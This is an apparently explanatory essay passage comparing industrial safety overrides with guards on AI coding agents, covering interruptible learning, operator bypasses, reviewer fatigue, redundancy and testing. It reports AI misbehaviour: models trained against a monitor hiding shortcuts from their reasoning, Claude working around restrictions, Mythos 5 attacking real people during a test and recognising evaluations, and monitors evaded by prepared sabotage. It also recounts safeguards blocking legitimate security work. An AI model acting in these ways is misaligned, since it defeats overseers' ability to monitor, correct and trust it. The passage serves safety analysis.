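A system can also change its behaviour without foreseeing any particular stop. Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford University showed this in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). They studied reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" gives the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or fetch boxes from outside. Fetching is more important, so it brings a larger reward. When it rains, as it often does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in. The robot's owners still want it to fetch boxes on dry days, but the interruptions may teach it to stay indoors, because trips outside so often end without a reward.

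Whether this happens depends on how the robot learns. Suppose sorting earns 1 point and fetching a box from outside earns 1.5. Going outside earns nothing by itself. The robot can then fetch a box or return without one, which earns 0. On half of its trips, a person forces it to return without a box.

Let Q(s, a) be the robot's estimate of the total reward it will get if it takes action a in state s. After each action, it moves the estimate towards a target made up of the immediate reward r and the estimated value of what comes next. Two standard methods calculate the target differently:

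- Q-learning: r + the highest Q(s′, b) for any action b
- Sarsa: r + Q(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the new state and a′ is the action the robot takes there. Q-learning uses the best available action, even if a person prevented the robot from taking it, whereas Sarsa uses what actually happened, including the forced returns.

| Method | Estimated value of going outside | What the robot learns to do |
|---|---|---|
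| Q-learning | 1.5 | Fetch boxes |
| Sarsa | 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.75 | Stay indoors and sort, for 1 point |
| Sarsa with Orseau and Armstrong's change | 1.5 | Fetch boxes |

Their small change to Sarsa keeps interruptions from affecting what the robot learns. When a person forces an action, the robot still carries it out, but its calculation uses the action its own policy would have chosen.

This protection requires the robot to keep trying each action. If a person interrupted every trip from the first day, the robot would never learn what fetching a box earns. The software also has to record interruptions correctly. If it logged a forced return as "pick up the box, reward 0", Q-learning would average that with the successful trips and also arrive at 0.75. The proofs for these two methods cover only agents with a limited number of states. Developers usually train language models with methods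 that learn from the actions the model actually took, so a language model doesn't automatically have Q-learning's protection.

Sometimes an agent should learn from a stop. If the coding agent's guard blocks a dangerous command, the company wants the agent to propose fewer such commands. But about five in six of the guard's stops are false alarms, so an agent that learned equally from every stop would mostly learn to avoid harmless commands.

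### Training a model against its monitor

Training can also make a model's behaviour harder to see. Suppose a developer wants a model to take fewer shortcuts, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. During training, the developer penalises the model whenever its written reasoning mentions a shortcut. The model can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by taking them without mentioning them in its reasoning.

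A monitor that only read the reasoning would raise fewer alarms in both cases, so the model would seem to improve even if it took as many shortcuts as before.

This could happen without the model knowing about a monitor or planning to deceive one. Training favours whatever avoids the penalty, and leaving out a sentence may be easier than solving the problem properly.

The same behaviour can have different causes. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) reported that in most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Claude could have planned this on the spot, or the behaviour could have come from earlier training that rewarded finished tasks.

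### Anticipation by the coding agent

Suppose the company in the running example retrains its agent with a penalty for every block. Before retraining, the agent took ten dangerous actions a day, of which the guard stopped 8.3 and missed 1.7. Afterwards it takes six, of which the guard stops three and misses three. The agent takes fewer dangerous actions and the guard logs 64 percent fewer justified stops, but the number of dangerous actions that get through has risen by about three-quarters.

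The company should therefore keep the guard's verdicts out of the agent's training. To make the agent safer, it can train on a separate set of actions judged by people or a different classifier. It should also have reviewers check a random sample of the actions the guard allowed, and never use their findings for training. If the guard blocks fewer actions but the reviewers find as much harm as before, the agent has probably become harder to monitor.

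The agent's ability to foresee a stop is a separate risk. If it knows that its session will end in ten minutes and that it will lose all unfinished work, it may skip a backup to finish in time, much as a trader sells before an expected trading halt. The company can remove most of the reason to rush by saving the work at the cutoff and letting a later session continue it.

To find out which cause is responsible, the company can change one thing at a time. It could tell the agent about the cutoff in half of its sessions, chosen at random. A difference between the halves would be evidence of foresight, because the model is the same in both. If the agent keeps notes between sessions, the company could clear them in half of the sessions to see whether the agent has learned from earlier blocks. To detect training pressure, the company would have to give the same tasks to the versions of the model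 from before and after retraining, though a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

These comparisons take time because dangerous actions are rare. If ten a day were split evenly between two halves, each half would have about 150 after 30 days. Chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 35, so the company could detect a change of about 25% but would probably miss one of 10%. It would also have to count the dangerous actions that the guard missed, because the guard's log would make an agent that had learned to avoid blocks look the safest.

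## When operators and users switch the override off

The guard's log also omits sessions in which somebody switched the guard off. People often have a sensible reason to do this, since an override frequently interrupts them but rarely prevents an accident, and the accident might mostly hurt somebody else. Regulators can abandon an override too, as China's did with its market-wide circuit breaker after four trading days.

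### Why people bypass an override

Suppose an engineer at the company in the running example bears the whole $2 cost of a false stop, in lost time, but only 1 percent of the $1,998 cost of a missed one. The company and its customers bear the rest. By the threshold rule, the company should stop any action with more than a 0.1 percent chance of being dangerous. The engineer's own threshold is

2 / (2 + 19.98) ≈ 9 percent.

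The engineer would accept the guard's current stops, because about 17 percent of them are justified. At these costs, the company should block everything the quick check flags, but the engineer would see the extra stops as a waste of time, because only about one in 800 of them would be justified.

A stricter guard can therefore make the company less safe. If a share b of the dangerous actions happens in sessions with the guard off, and the guard misses a share m of the rest, the share that gets through is

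b + (1 − b) × m.

If nobody bypasses the guard, 17 percent of dangerous actions get through at the present setting and 6.6 percent at the strict one. If the strict setting led people to switch the guard off for more than about 11 percent of the work, more dangerous actions would get through than at the present setting.

Experience can also make a bypass seem safe. Suppose a plant needs a certain trip on one startup in 20. Operators who always bypass it have about a 60 percent chance of getting through ten startups without harm. If they do, they may conclude that the trip is unnecessary.

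### Bypasses that plants allow

Some bypasses are unavoidable. A low-pressure trip shuts a plant down because low pressure may mean a leak. But pressure is always low before startup, so operators have to bypass the trip to start the plant. Technicians also need bypasses to test and repair sensors without shutting the plant down each time.

On US offshore platforms, operators may take safety devices out of service only for startup, maintenance or testing, according to eCFR's *§ 250.869 General platform operations*. They must bypass as few devices as possible, flag each one, and have the affected equipment monitored by someone who can shut it down. They need the regulator's approval to bypass part of the emergency shutdown system for a startup.

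IEC 61511, as quoted by the trade website Instrumentation Tools, sets similar conditions. A plant may keep running with a safety device bypassed only if a hazard analysis has found that substitute measures reduce the risk enough. Someone has to authorise each bypass and log it, and operators must know how long it may last. The alarms and the manual shutdown button should keep working throughout.

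The time limit and the substitute measures make a large difference. In the pressure vessel from the first section, the trip fails on one demand in 100. If the plant bypasses it for 1 percent of the year, or about 88 hours, the chance of failure on demand becomes

0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.0199,

which doubles the expected frequency of an explosion. If somebody watches the pressure during the bypass and shuts the plant down on nine demands out of ten, the figure is

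0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0109,

an increase of only 9 percent. Nine out of ten is the most that designers should assume for a person responding to an ordinary alarm, according to HSE's *Inspection of Loss of Containment (LOC)*, the British safety regulator's guide for its offshore inspectors. The calculation also assumes that danger is no more likely during a bypass than at other times, which is optimistic for a startup.

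Instrumentation Tools warns that a long approval process can delay a bypass the plant needs, and that people may then find an unsafe way around the process.

### The Bayer CropScience explosion

On August 28, 2008, a tank exploded at Bayer CropScience's pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, killing two workers. Authorities told more than 40,000 people to stay indoors. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011) explains how a habit of bypassing interlocks, which are automatic locks on equipment, contributed to the explosion.

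The tank broke down leftover methomyl, a pesticide ingredient, in hot solvent. Methomyl gives off heat as it decomposes, and it decomposes faster when it is hotter or more concentrated. Operators were supposed to fill about 30 percent of the tank with clean solvent, circulate it and heat it to 135°C before adding any methomyl, so that the methomyl would break down as it arrived instead of building up. Interlocks kept the feed valve shut until the solvent was hot enough and circulating.

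But the heater could only reach about 130°C, so some operators had become used to bypassing the temperature interlock and opening the valve 5 to 10 degrees early, letting the reaction supply the remaining heat. This worked because the tank already held plenty of hot solvent, but with the interlock bypassed, nothing ensured that the solvent was there.

In August 2008, the plant was restarting with a new tank and a new control system. At about 4 a.m. on the day of the explosion, an operator began feeding methomyl waste into the tank, which was cold and nearly empty because nobody had added the solvent. Operators had bypassed the temperature interlock, and programmers had left the circulation interlock bypassed. The new system required a password to bypass a safety interlock, but supervisors commonly stayed logged in so that operators could bypass interlocks that caused trouble during startup.

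The waste contained up to 40 percent methomyl instead of the usual 22, because methomyl had stayed dissolved instead of forming crystals and had gone on to the tank. This also raised the liquid level in the centrifuges, which separate methomyl crystals from liquid, so another interlock kept stopping them. Operators blamed the stops on faulty equipment and bypassed that interlock as well.

That evening, the temperature in the tank began to rise. The heat came from the methomyl, but the operator thought the heater was working, when in fact a closed valve was keeping steam out of it. At 10:25 p.m. a high-pressure alarm sounded. The operator suspected a blocked vent and sent two workers to check. The tank exploded at 10:33 as they approached.

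Bayer's 2005 hazard review team had concluded that the tank needed no further protection, partly because they assumed the interlocks would always be active. Yet the team knew operators could make unauthorised changes to the control system. The Chemical Safety Board recommended that Bayer check every scenario in its hazard reviews for the risk of intentional bypass.

The bypass was one of several causes. Operators were poorly trained on the new system, nobody acted on laboratory results showing too much methomyl, and many staff had been working 60 to 70 hours a week. Managers shared responsibility for the bypass, because operators had bypassed the interlock in earlier runs "with managers' knowledge", according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Issues Report on 2008 Bayer CropScience Explosion* (2011). A working temperature interlock would have kept the feed valve shut on a cold tank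 despite the other mistakes, and a stronger heater would have removed the reason to bypass it.

### Approving without reading

People who use coding agents can leave a check on but defeat it by approving every request. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approved 97 percent of permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent if only one action in 1,000 were dangerous, as in the running example. The same users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented, which is stronger evidence that they review prompts less carefully, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

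A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62 percent of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The 62 percent includes people who clicked only once, so it overstates how many regularly work without checks.

A standing permission can be broader than the user realises. If a user allows all Python commands, the agent can run almost anything, because a Python script can delete files or send data. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) concludes that "always allow" choices reduce fatigue but silently widen what the agent may do. Auto mode suspends such broad rules while it is on, because they would let commands skip the classifier.

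*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that people may keep approving an agent's actions out of habit, fatigue or a need to get on with their work, not because they trust it more. A tool that offers "always allow" after ten approvals could therefore turn a tired user's habit into permanent permission.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the agent's actions had been approved automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. Some reports fell into both groups. These counts don't measure how much riskier it is to skip the prompts, because they leave out everyone who skipped them without harm.

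### The study of 1,053 testers

In Anthropic's study, paid testers refused 13.6 percent of the planted dangerous commands, and the classifier blocked 89 percent. A research vendor ran the sessions and changed only the text of one permission prompt in each. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
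| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the testers or the classifier could have blocked a command, together they would have stopped 943 commands (89.6 percent), barely more than the classifier stopped alone. The testers refused 5 percent of the commands that the classifier allowed and 15 percent of those it blocked, so the testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands.

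Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate didn't change. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been less careful from the start, because people who click without reading get through prompts faster.

The testers had no projects of their own at risk, and approving the command could do no harm, so those who realised this had little reason to read closely. The study therefore probably doesn't show how well engineers protect their own work. Real engineers have more to lose, but they also have deadlines, and the dangerous commands they see may be less obvious. Anthropic commissioned the study and sells the product that did well in it. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent, so the 89 percent has to be read alongside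 auto mode's low false-stop rate, which comes from separate tests.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users had chosen the mode themselves. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories for Anthropic, describes an engineer who normally uses auto mode but checks each action by hand when working on production infrastructure. If many engineers do the same, manual sessions include more of the work that can cause serious harm, which could explain part of the difference.

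### Reviewing over several months

In *Habituation at the Gate*, a study from outside Anthropic, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who reviewed code changes that AI agents had proposed to open-source projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the earlier part of each person's record to 36.8 percent in the later part. Comments per review fell from 1.01 in the first tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Over a similar period, approvals of human-written changes in the same projects fell, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

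The agents may have been writing better code, which Yu and colleagues couldn't measure directly. Yu and colleagues think habituation is more likely, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their comments most. But better code could produce the same pattern, since a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has less to write.

These reviewers still approved only about a third of the changes, and half of them did 17 or fewer reviews in seven months. A coding agent may show its user hundreds of prompts in a session. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a limited budget, and contrasts a guard that sends a person five actions a day with one that sends 500. In the running example, one action in 1,000 is dangerous, but about one in six of the 48 actions the guard stops each day are. A person who reviewed only those stops would have more reason to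 keep reading than one who reviewed every action.

Users can approve fewer of an AI agent's actions by hand without overseeing it less. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users let more actions through automatically but also interrupt their agents more often.

### Exemptions and unguarded models

Anthropic's verified-access programmes relax some safeguards for approved security staff and biologists, whose work Fable 5's classifiers often blocked. This resembles an authorised bypass in a plant. ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an angry blog post by an engineer, criticises the security programme for making applicants provide an identity document, wait several working days and give up any exemption from data retention, when they may still be refused. The retention rule could substitute for the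 relaxed safeguards, because stored conversations would let Anthropic look for misuse afterwards.

The engineer had asked Claude Code to look for security problems in his own product. It found one that needed a one-line fix, but the safeguards stopped it during the work. Instead of applying for an exemption, he used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. GLM confirmed the flaw and helped him fix it. Hugging Face also used an open-weight model when its usual one refused to investigate the July break-in. Two cases are too few to show how common this is, but both users were doing legitimate work.

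When a user moves to an unguarded model, the provider can no longer detect misuse, and it may never learn that its classifier was wrong. A slow exemption process makes this problem worse. A provider could grant narrow exemptions quickly, such as permission to fix code the user can prove they control, and keep longer checks for broader access. Each exemption should expire, because anyone who takes over a verified account also gets its permissions.

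### A weak parallel in the brain

The nearest case in the brain to switching off an override is a side effect of deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, since people don't switch off their own stop pathway to save time. People usually slow down when choosing between two options that seem about equally good. In 2007, the neuroscientist Michael Frank and colleagues reported that patients with stimulators in the subthalamic nucleus didn't slow down in this way when the stimulation was on.

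Later evidence is mixed. *Impulsivity and Compulsivity After Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson’s Disease* (Scherrer, Smith and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 20 years of research. Most studies found fewer impulse-control disorders after surgery, but patients often take less medication after surgery, which could explain the improvement. Comparisons with the stimulator on and off gave less consistent results. *In Parkinson’s disease dopaminergic medication and deep brain stimulation* tested 20 patients and found that stimulation combined with medication made them more impulsive in their movements. Neither treatment affected performance on a test of whether people decide before gathering enough evidence.

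This is a weak parallel to bypass, because the patients weren't trying to avoid false stops. The stimulation was meant to treat their symptoms, and it disturbed a circuit that also helps with stopping.

### How an auditor can spot a bypass

The first three plant examples in this table come from the warning signs HSE's guide lists for inspectors, and the fourth comes from Bayer. The signs for a coding agent are suggested equivalents.

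| What to look for | In a plant | With a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| A bypass that has lasted too long | An emergency shutdown override stays on for more than one shift | A temporary permission has no end date |
| Easy access to the bypass | Keys stay in the override panel | An administrator's login is open to the whole team |
| A bypass that supervisors don't know about | A technician sets an override at a remote panel without telling the control room | An engineer turns the guard off on their own computer |
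| The same bypass again and again | Operators bypass the same interlock at each startup | Many users write the same "always allow" rule |

An auditor can also compare the commands run on the company's servers against those the guard checked. Any command that appears only in the servers' records bypassed the guard. This works even if nobody logged the bypass, but it can't detect work that engineers have moved to other systems.

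Yu and colleagues suggest flagging long runs of approvals to find reviewers who have stopped reading. This suits code review better than permission prompts. If each decision is independent, a reviewer who approves 37 percent of changes will approve a given ten in a row only about once in 20,000 times. But at a 97 percent approval rate, a given 50 in a row will all be approved 22 percent of the time. For prompts, response time is a better sign that someone has stopped reading, because nobody can review a long command in half a second.

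In the running example, suppose a quarter of the agent's work runs with the guard off and the dangerous actions are spread evenly. The number that gets through each day is then

0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 1.7 ≈ 3.8,

compared with 1.7 if the guard is always on. Halving the guard's miss rate would reduce the total to 3.1. Cutting the share of work done with the guard off from 25 to 10 percent would reduce it to 2.5, so the company should start there.

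A company could let one named engineer bypass the guard that checks an AI agent's commands, for one task and only until the end of that day. As substitute protection, the agent would work from a fresh snapshot with credentials that can't reach customer data. The guard should keep checking commands without blocking them, just as a plant keeps alarms active when it bypasses an automatic shutdown, so that the company can see what the guard would have stopped.

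The company should also find out why people keep asking for a bypass. If the guard keeps blocking harmless actions because its settings lack some fact, adding that fact would remove the reason for the bypass.

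## Redundancy and testing

An override can be broken even if nobody has switched it off. A fault in a plant's normal controls soon shows, because the pressure drifts or the product comes out wrong. But a shutdown valve that has rusted open looks the same as a working one until the plant needs it. Engineers therefore have to estimate how likely an override is to fail, and look for hidden faults before it is needed.

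### Probability of failure on demand

A single device's probability of failure on demand (the chance that it fails when needed) depends on λ, the rate at which it develops dangerous faults, and T, the time between proof tests. Dangerous faults are hidden faults that would keep the device from acting. In a proof test, a technician makes the device act and repairs it if it doesn't.

Just after a test, the device works. The chance that it has since developed a hidden fault then rises steadily, from zero to about λT just before the next test. A demand can come at any time, so the figure that matters is the average:

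probability of failure on demand = λT / 2.

A sensor with 0.02 dangerous failures a year (one in 50 years) and a yearly test has an average probability of 0.02 × 1 / 2 = 0.01 of being unable to respond when needed. If the plant tests it only every two years, the probability doubles to 0.02. The interval can change without anyone deciding to change it. *Guidelines for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase* (Hauge and Lundteigen, 2008) warns that the test interval in a plant's maintenance software sometimes conflicts with the one assumed in the safety calculations.

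The standards for plant safety systems group these probabilities into four safety integrity levels.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Reduction in accidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

A level applies to the whole chain of sensor, logic and valve, and the chain's probability of failure is roughly the sum of theirs. The sensor above, at exactly 0.01, would keep its chain out of level 2 even if the logic and valve never failed.

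### Two sensors or three

A plant can improve reliability by installing more sensors and combining their signals through voting. In one-out-of-two voting, either sensor can shut the plant down, while two-out-of-three voting requires shutdown signals from at least two sensors.

With one-out-of-two voting, the plant misses a demand only if both sensors have failed. If their faults are independent, the probability of this is (λt)² at time t after a test, which averages λ²T²/3 over the test interval T. Multiplying the two sensors' average failure probabilities would give λ²T²/4, which is too low because both sensors are most likely to have failed at the same time, just before the next test. Two-out-of-three voting fails if any two sensors have failed. Three sensors make three pairs, so its average failure probability is three times that of one-out-of-two voting, or λ²T².

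But faults are seldom fully independent. Two sensors from one factory batch may have the same defect, and a technician who miscalibrates one will probably miscalibrate the other. Engineers call this common-cause failure. They usually model it by assuming that a share β of each device's failures hits all the devices at once. In the formulas that Ye sets out, the probabilities become:

- One out of two: [(1 − β)λT]² / 3 + βλT / 2
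- Two out of three: [(1 − β)λT]² + βλT / 2

The table uses 0.02 dangerous failures per sensor a year, yearly tests and a common-cause share of 10 percent. For false stops, the assumptions are one false alarm per sensor every 50 years, repair within three days and the same common-cause share.

| Voting | Failure on demand, no shared faults | Failure on demand, 10% shared | False stops, 10% shared |
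|---|---|---|---|
| One out of one | 0.01 | 0.01 | One in 50 years |
| One out of two | 0.00013 | 0.0011 | One in 25 years |
| Two out of three | 0.0004 | 0.0013 | One in about 500 years |

One-out-of-two voting misses the fewest demands but doubles the false stops, because either sensor can cause one. Two-out-of-three voting misses slightly more demands but makes false stops rare, because one bad sensor can't cause or prevent a shutdown. The third sensor is usually worth its price in a plant where a shutdown is expensive or dangerous.

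Shared faults account for about 90 percent of the failure probability in one-out-of-two voting and about three-quarters in two-out-of-three. They also lower both arrangements from level 3 to level 2. Adding a third sensor to one-out-of-two voting, so that any of the three could shut the plant down, would reduce its failure probability only from 0.0011 to 0.0010. Halving the shared faults would reduce it to 0.0006.

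A plant can reduce shared faults by buying sensors of different makes and having different people calibrate them. It can also schedule the yearly tests of two sensors six months apart instead of on the same day. If technicians always check the other sensor when they find one broken, a shared fault stays hidden for three months on average instead of six. This roughly halves the probability of failure without any extra tests.

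The right value of β is hard to know, and it may differ between the two kinds of error. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a stuck actuator (the part that moves a valve), which can keep the valve from closing but can't make it close too early.

The same arithmetic applies to guard models. The company in the running example could use two guards and let either one block an action. If each missed 17 percent of dangerous actions independently, together they would miss 2.9 percent. If half of each guard's misses were cases that fool both, they would miss about 9 percent. In both cases, false stops could rise from 40 a day to nearly 80. The company should therefore run both guards on the same dangerous cases and count the shared misses before paying for the second one.

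### The switch at Buncefield

On the night of December 10, 2005, a tank at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England, was filling with petrol. According to the regulators' report, Competent Authority Strategic Management Group's *Buncefield*, the tank had a gauge that staff used to monitor the filling and an independent high-level switch meant to shut the operation down if the tank overfilled. The gauge stuck and the switch didn't work. Petrol poured out, and early the next morning the vapour exploded. The explosion injured more than 40 people but killed no one.

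The switch at Buncefield was inoperable because nobody had fitted the padlock that held its test lever in place, not because it had worn out. *CAST Analysis of the Buncefield Incident* (Elliott, 2016) lists a requirement that technicians replace the padlock after each test to keep the lever from falling. According to Human Factors 101's *Buncefield 11 December 2005*, the supplier never made the padlock's importance clear to the installer, the maintenance contractor or the site operator.

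In a proof test, a technician who worked the lever, saw the alarm and left would have recorded a pass, even if the lever then dropped and disabled the switch. A test procedure therefore has to end with a check that the device is back in its working position. IChemE, the British-based institution of chemical engineers, notes that maintenance tests showed a working switch while operating staff said it was not working. The depot had also run tanks for months without working switches.

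The gauge had been sticking on and off since August. JRC, the European Commission's research centre, reports that staff began using alarm clocks to time the filling. The tank's ordinary alarms used the same gauge, so they gave no warning that night.

The gauge and the switch were separate devices and failed in different ways, but both relied on the same managers and contractors to notice and repair faults. A switch of another make would have relied on them too. A calculation like the one for the pressure vessel in the first section would have missed this shared dependence and multiplied the two failure rates. According to HSE's *Buncefield response*, the authorities secured convictions against five companies, which had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs.

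Even a properly run test may check only part of the chain. Some tests send a false signal to the logic but never move the valve. If yearly tests find 90 percent of a device's dangerous faults, and the rest stay hidden until the plant replaces the device after ten years, the probability of failure on demand is

0.9 × 0.02 × 1 / 2 + 0.1 × 0.02 × 10 / 2 = 0.019.

The faults that the test can't find are a tenth of the total but contribute more than half of the risk.

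Test results also show whether the assumed failure rate was right. Under Hauge and Lundteigen's guidelines, plants set a target, record the failures they find, and change the test interval if necessary. If a plant has 100 identical sensors and each is assumed to have 0.02 dangerous faults a year, it should find about two a year. If it finds six in a year, bad luck is a poor explanation, because chance alone would produce six or more in only about one year in 60.

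### When the stop never starts

When a person fails to stop a movement, the stopping process may have been too slow, or it may never have started. Psychologists call the second case a trigger failure. It can happen because the person missed the stop signal, or saw it and did not react. In the stop-signal task, a trigger failure and a stop that is too slow end in the same button press.

Trigger failures make people's stopping look slower than it is. In the earlier example of the race model, go times averaged 500 milliseconds and the stop process took 220. Suppose the stop process never starts on 20 percent of stop trials. The computer still adjusts the delay until people press on half of the stop trials. Out of 100 stop trials, people press on 20 because the stop process never starts, so the go process can win the race on only 30 of the other 80. The delay therefore has to be shorter, about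 248 milliseconds instead of 280. The standard method subtracts the delay from the median go time and estimates that stopping takes 252 milliseconds, although the stop process took 220 whenever it started.

An error of 32 milliseconds matters because researchers use the task to compare groups, such as people with and without attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. A group that stops just as fast but triggers the stopping process less reliably would seem to stop more slowly.

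Verbruggen and colleagues suggest adding some trials in which the stop signal appears together with the go cue. In the example, the stop process would then finish before the go process 99.7 percent of the time, so nearly every press on these trials would result from a trigger failure. Researchers should leave these trials out of the estimate of stopping time, partly because the brain may stop somewhat differently when the two signals coincide. Some statistical methods can estimate the rate of trigger failures directly but may need more trials. A stop signal that is easy to notice may prevent some of the failures.

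A company should sort a guard's missed stops in the same way. If the software never sent the command to the guard, a more accurate classifier won't help.

### How many tests are enough

A guard that catches every dangerous case in a test may still have a substantial miss rate. If it misses a share p of dangerous cases, the chance that it catches all n cases in a test is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest miss rate that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

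(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Zero misses in 30 cases shows only that the miss rate is probably below 10 percent. The company needs about 300 cases without a miss to show that the rate is below 1 percent, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1 percent.

The guard also has to be much better than the target to have a fair chance of passing. A guard that misses 0.5 percent of cases has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 300 without a miss, while one that misses 0.1 percent has a 74 percent chance. To allow one miss and still show a rate below 1 percent, the company needs about 475 cases.

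Tests on 52 real cases put auto mode's miss rate between about 9 and 30 percent. Estimating it to within about 3 percentage points would take roughly 600 cases. Real cases are slow to collect because Anthropic had to find sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore leaves out any dangerous action that nobody noticed.

Synthetic cases are easier to produce than real ones. Auto mode missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside, with a margin of error of only about 1.5 percentage points. But that figure covers only one kind of danger, and only attempts generated for the test. The company may also learn little more from 300 versions of one deletion command than from the first.

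Plants cannot gather this evidence from real demands, because a trip needed once in ten years would take 3,000 years to accumulate 300 demands. They rely instead on the failure rates of parts, which they can measure across thousands of similar sensors and valves.

Stock exchanges also have little live experience with circuit breakers. The American market-wide breaker worked all four times in March 2020, but four successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 53 percent. Exchanges therefore run rehearsals. The New York Stock Exchange's permanent circuit-breaker rule, approved in 2022, requires trading firms designated by the exchange to join at least one industry-wide test a year. The firms must attest that they were able, or tried, to receive the messages that halt and resume trading and to send orders afterwards. A rehearsal can show that the machinery works, but not how frightened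 investors will behave during a halt.

### Why guard models don't fit the integrity levels

A guard with a 5 percent miss rate might seem to have reached level 1, but calling it that would be misleading.

The probabilities in the table apply to overrides that face at most one demand a year, but the guard in the running example faces ten a day. For frequent demands, the standards use the rate of dangerous failures per hour instead, and level 1 allows fewer than one failure in about 11 years. The guard misses 1.7 dangerous actions a day. Even if it missed only one in 1,000, a dangerous action would get through every 100 days on average. Many of these actions would do far less harm than a plant explosion, so the company may not need such a strict limit, but it can't claim that the guard meets one of the table's levels.

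The formula λT/2 also assumes that a device works until a random fault breaks it, and that a test and a repair make it as good as new. A guard model misses a command because of a wrong judgement it learned in training, not because it has worn out, so it will probably miss the same command again tomorrow. Testing it twice as often wouldn't halve its miss rate. The standards treat mistakes in ordinary software separately from random faults, by setting requirements for how engineers write and check the code. Those requirements are hard to apply to a guard model because nobody writes its judgements line by line. The field also lacks the decades of records that plants have for valves. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

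Unlike the pressure in a vessel, a person who wants to misuse an AI agent can look for the weakest safeguard by trying different requests until one works. A monitor's average miss rate over a fixed set of cases may therefore be far lower than its miss rate against this person. *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one monitor missed 0.2 percent of sabotage attempts in standard tests but up to 23 percent when researchers prepared the attempts more carefully.

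### Tests that the model recognises

Unlike a pressure vessel, an AI agent may behave differently when it is being tested. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report on AISI's pre-release testing of new models. They found that many of the properties that let people monitor agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

AISI's companion post, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, appeared on December 2, 2026. In 96 percent of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be under evaluation. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 also reported this result.

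If a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, good test results are weak evidence of how it behaves in real use. In the worst case, only the 4 percent of runs in which the model suspected nothing would count. A test of 300 runs without a dangerous action would then contain only 12 useful runs, and the highest plausible rate of dangerous behaviour would rise from 1 percent to 22 percent.

The true picture is probably better than that, because a model can suspect a test and still behave as it would have otherwise. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a more direct measure from Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2. An investigator used tools that read the model's internal state to look for signs that it was treating the situation as a test. In 43 percent of audit transcripts, those signs were linked to a concrete choice the model made, compared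 with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether these choices made the model look safer, or by how much.

This gap makes improvements hard to interpret. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in a test, but AISI and Anthropic disagreed about whether this was because of training or because the models recognized the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

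Bad behaviour in a test is stronger evidence than good behaviour. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to take such behaviour seriously even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

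More realistic tests may help. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that tests models as coding assistants inside an AI lab, a job they already do. A company can also test the guard without involving the agent, by replaying recorded commands to it. The agent can't spoil that test by behaving well, but the test covers only mistakes that past agents made.

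### Red-teaming, shadow deployment and planted cases

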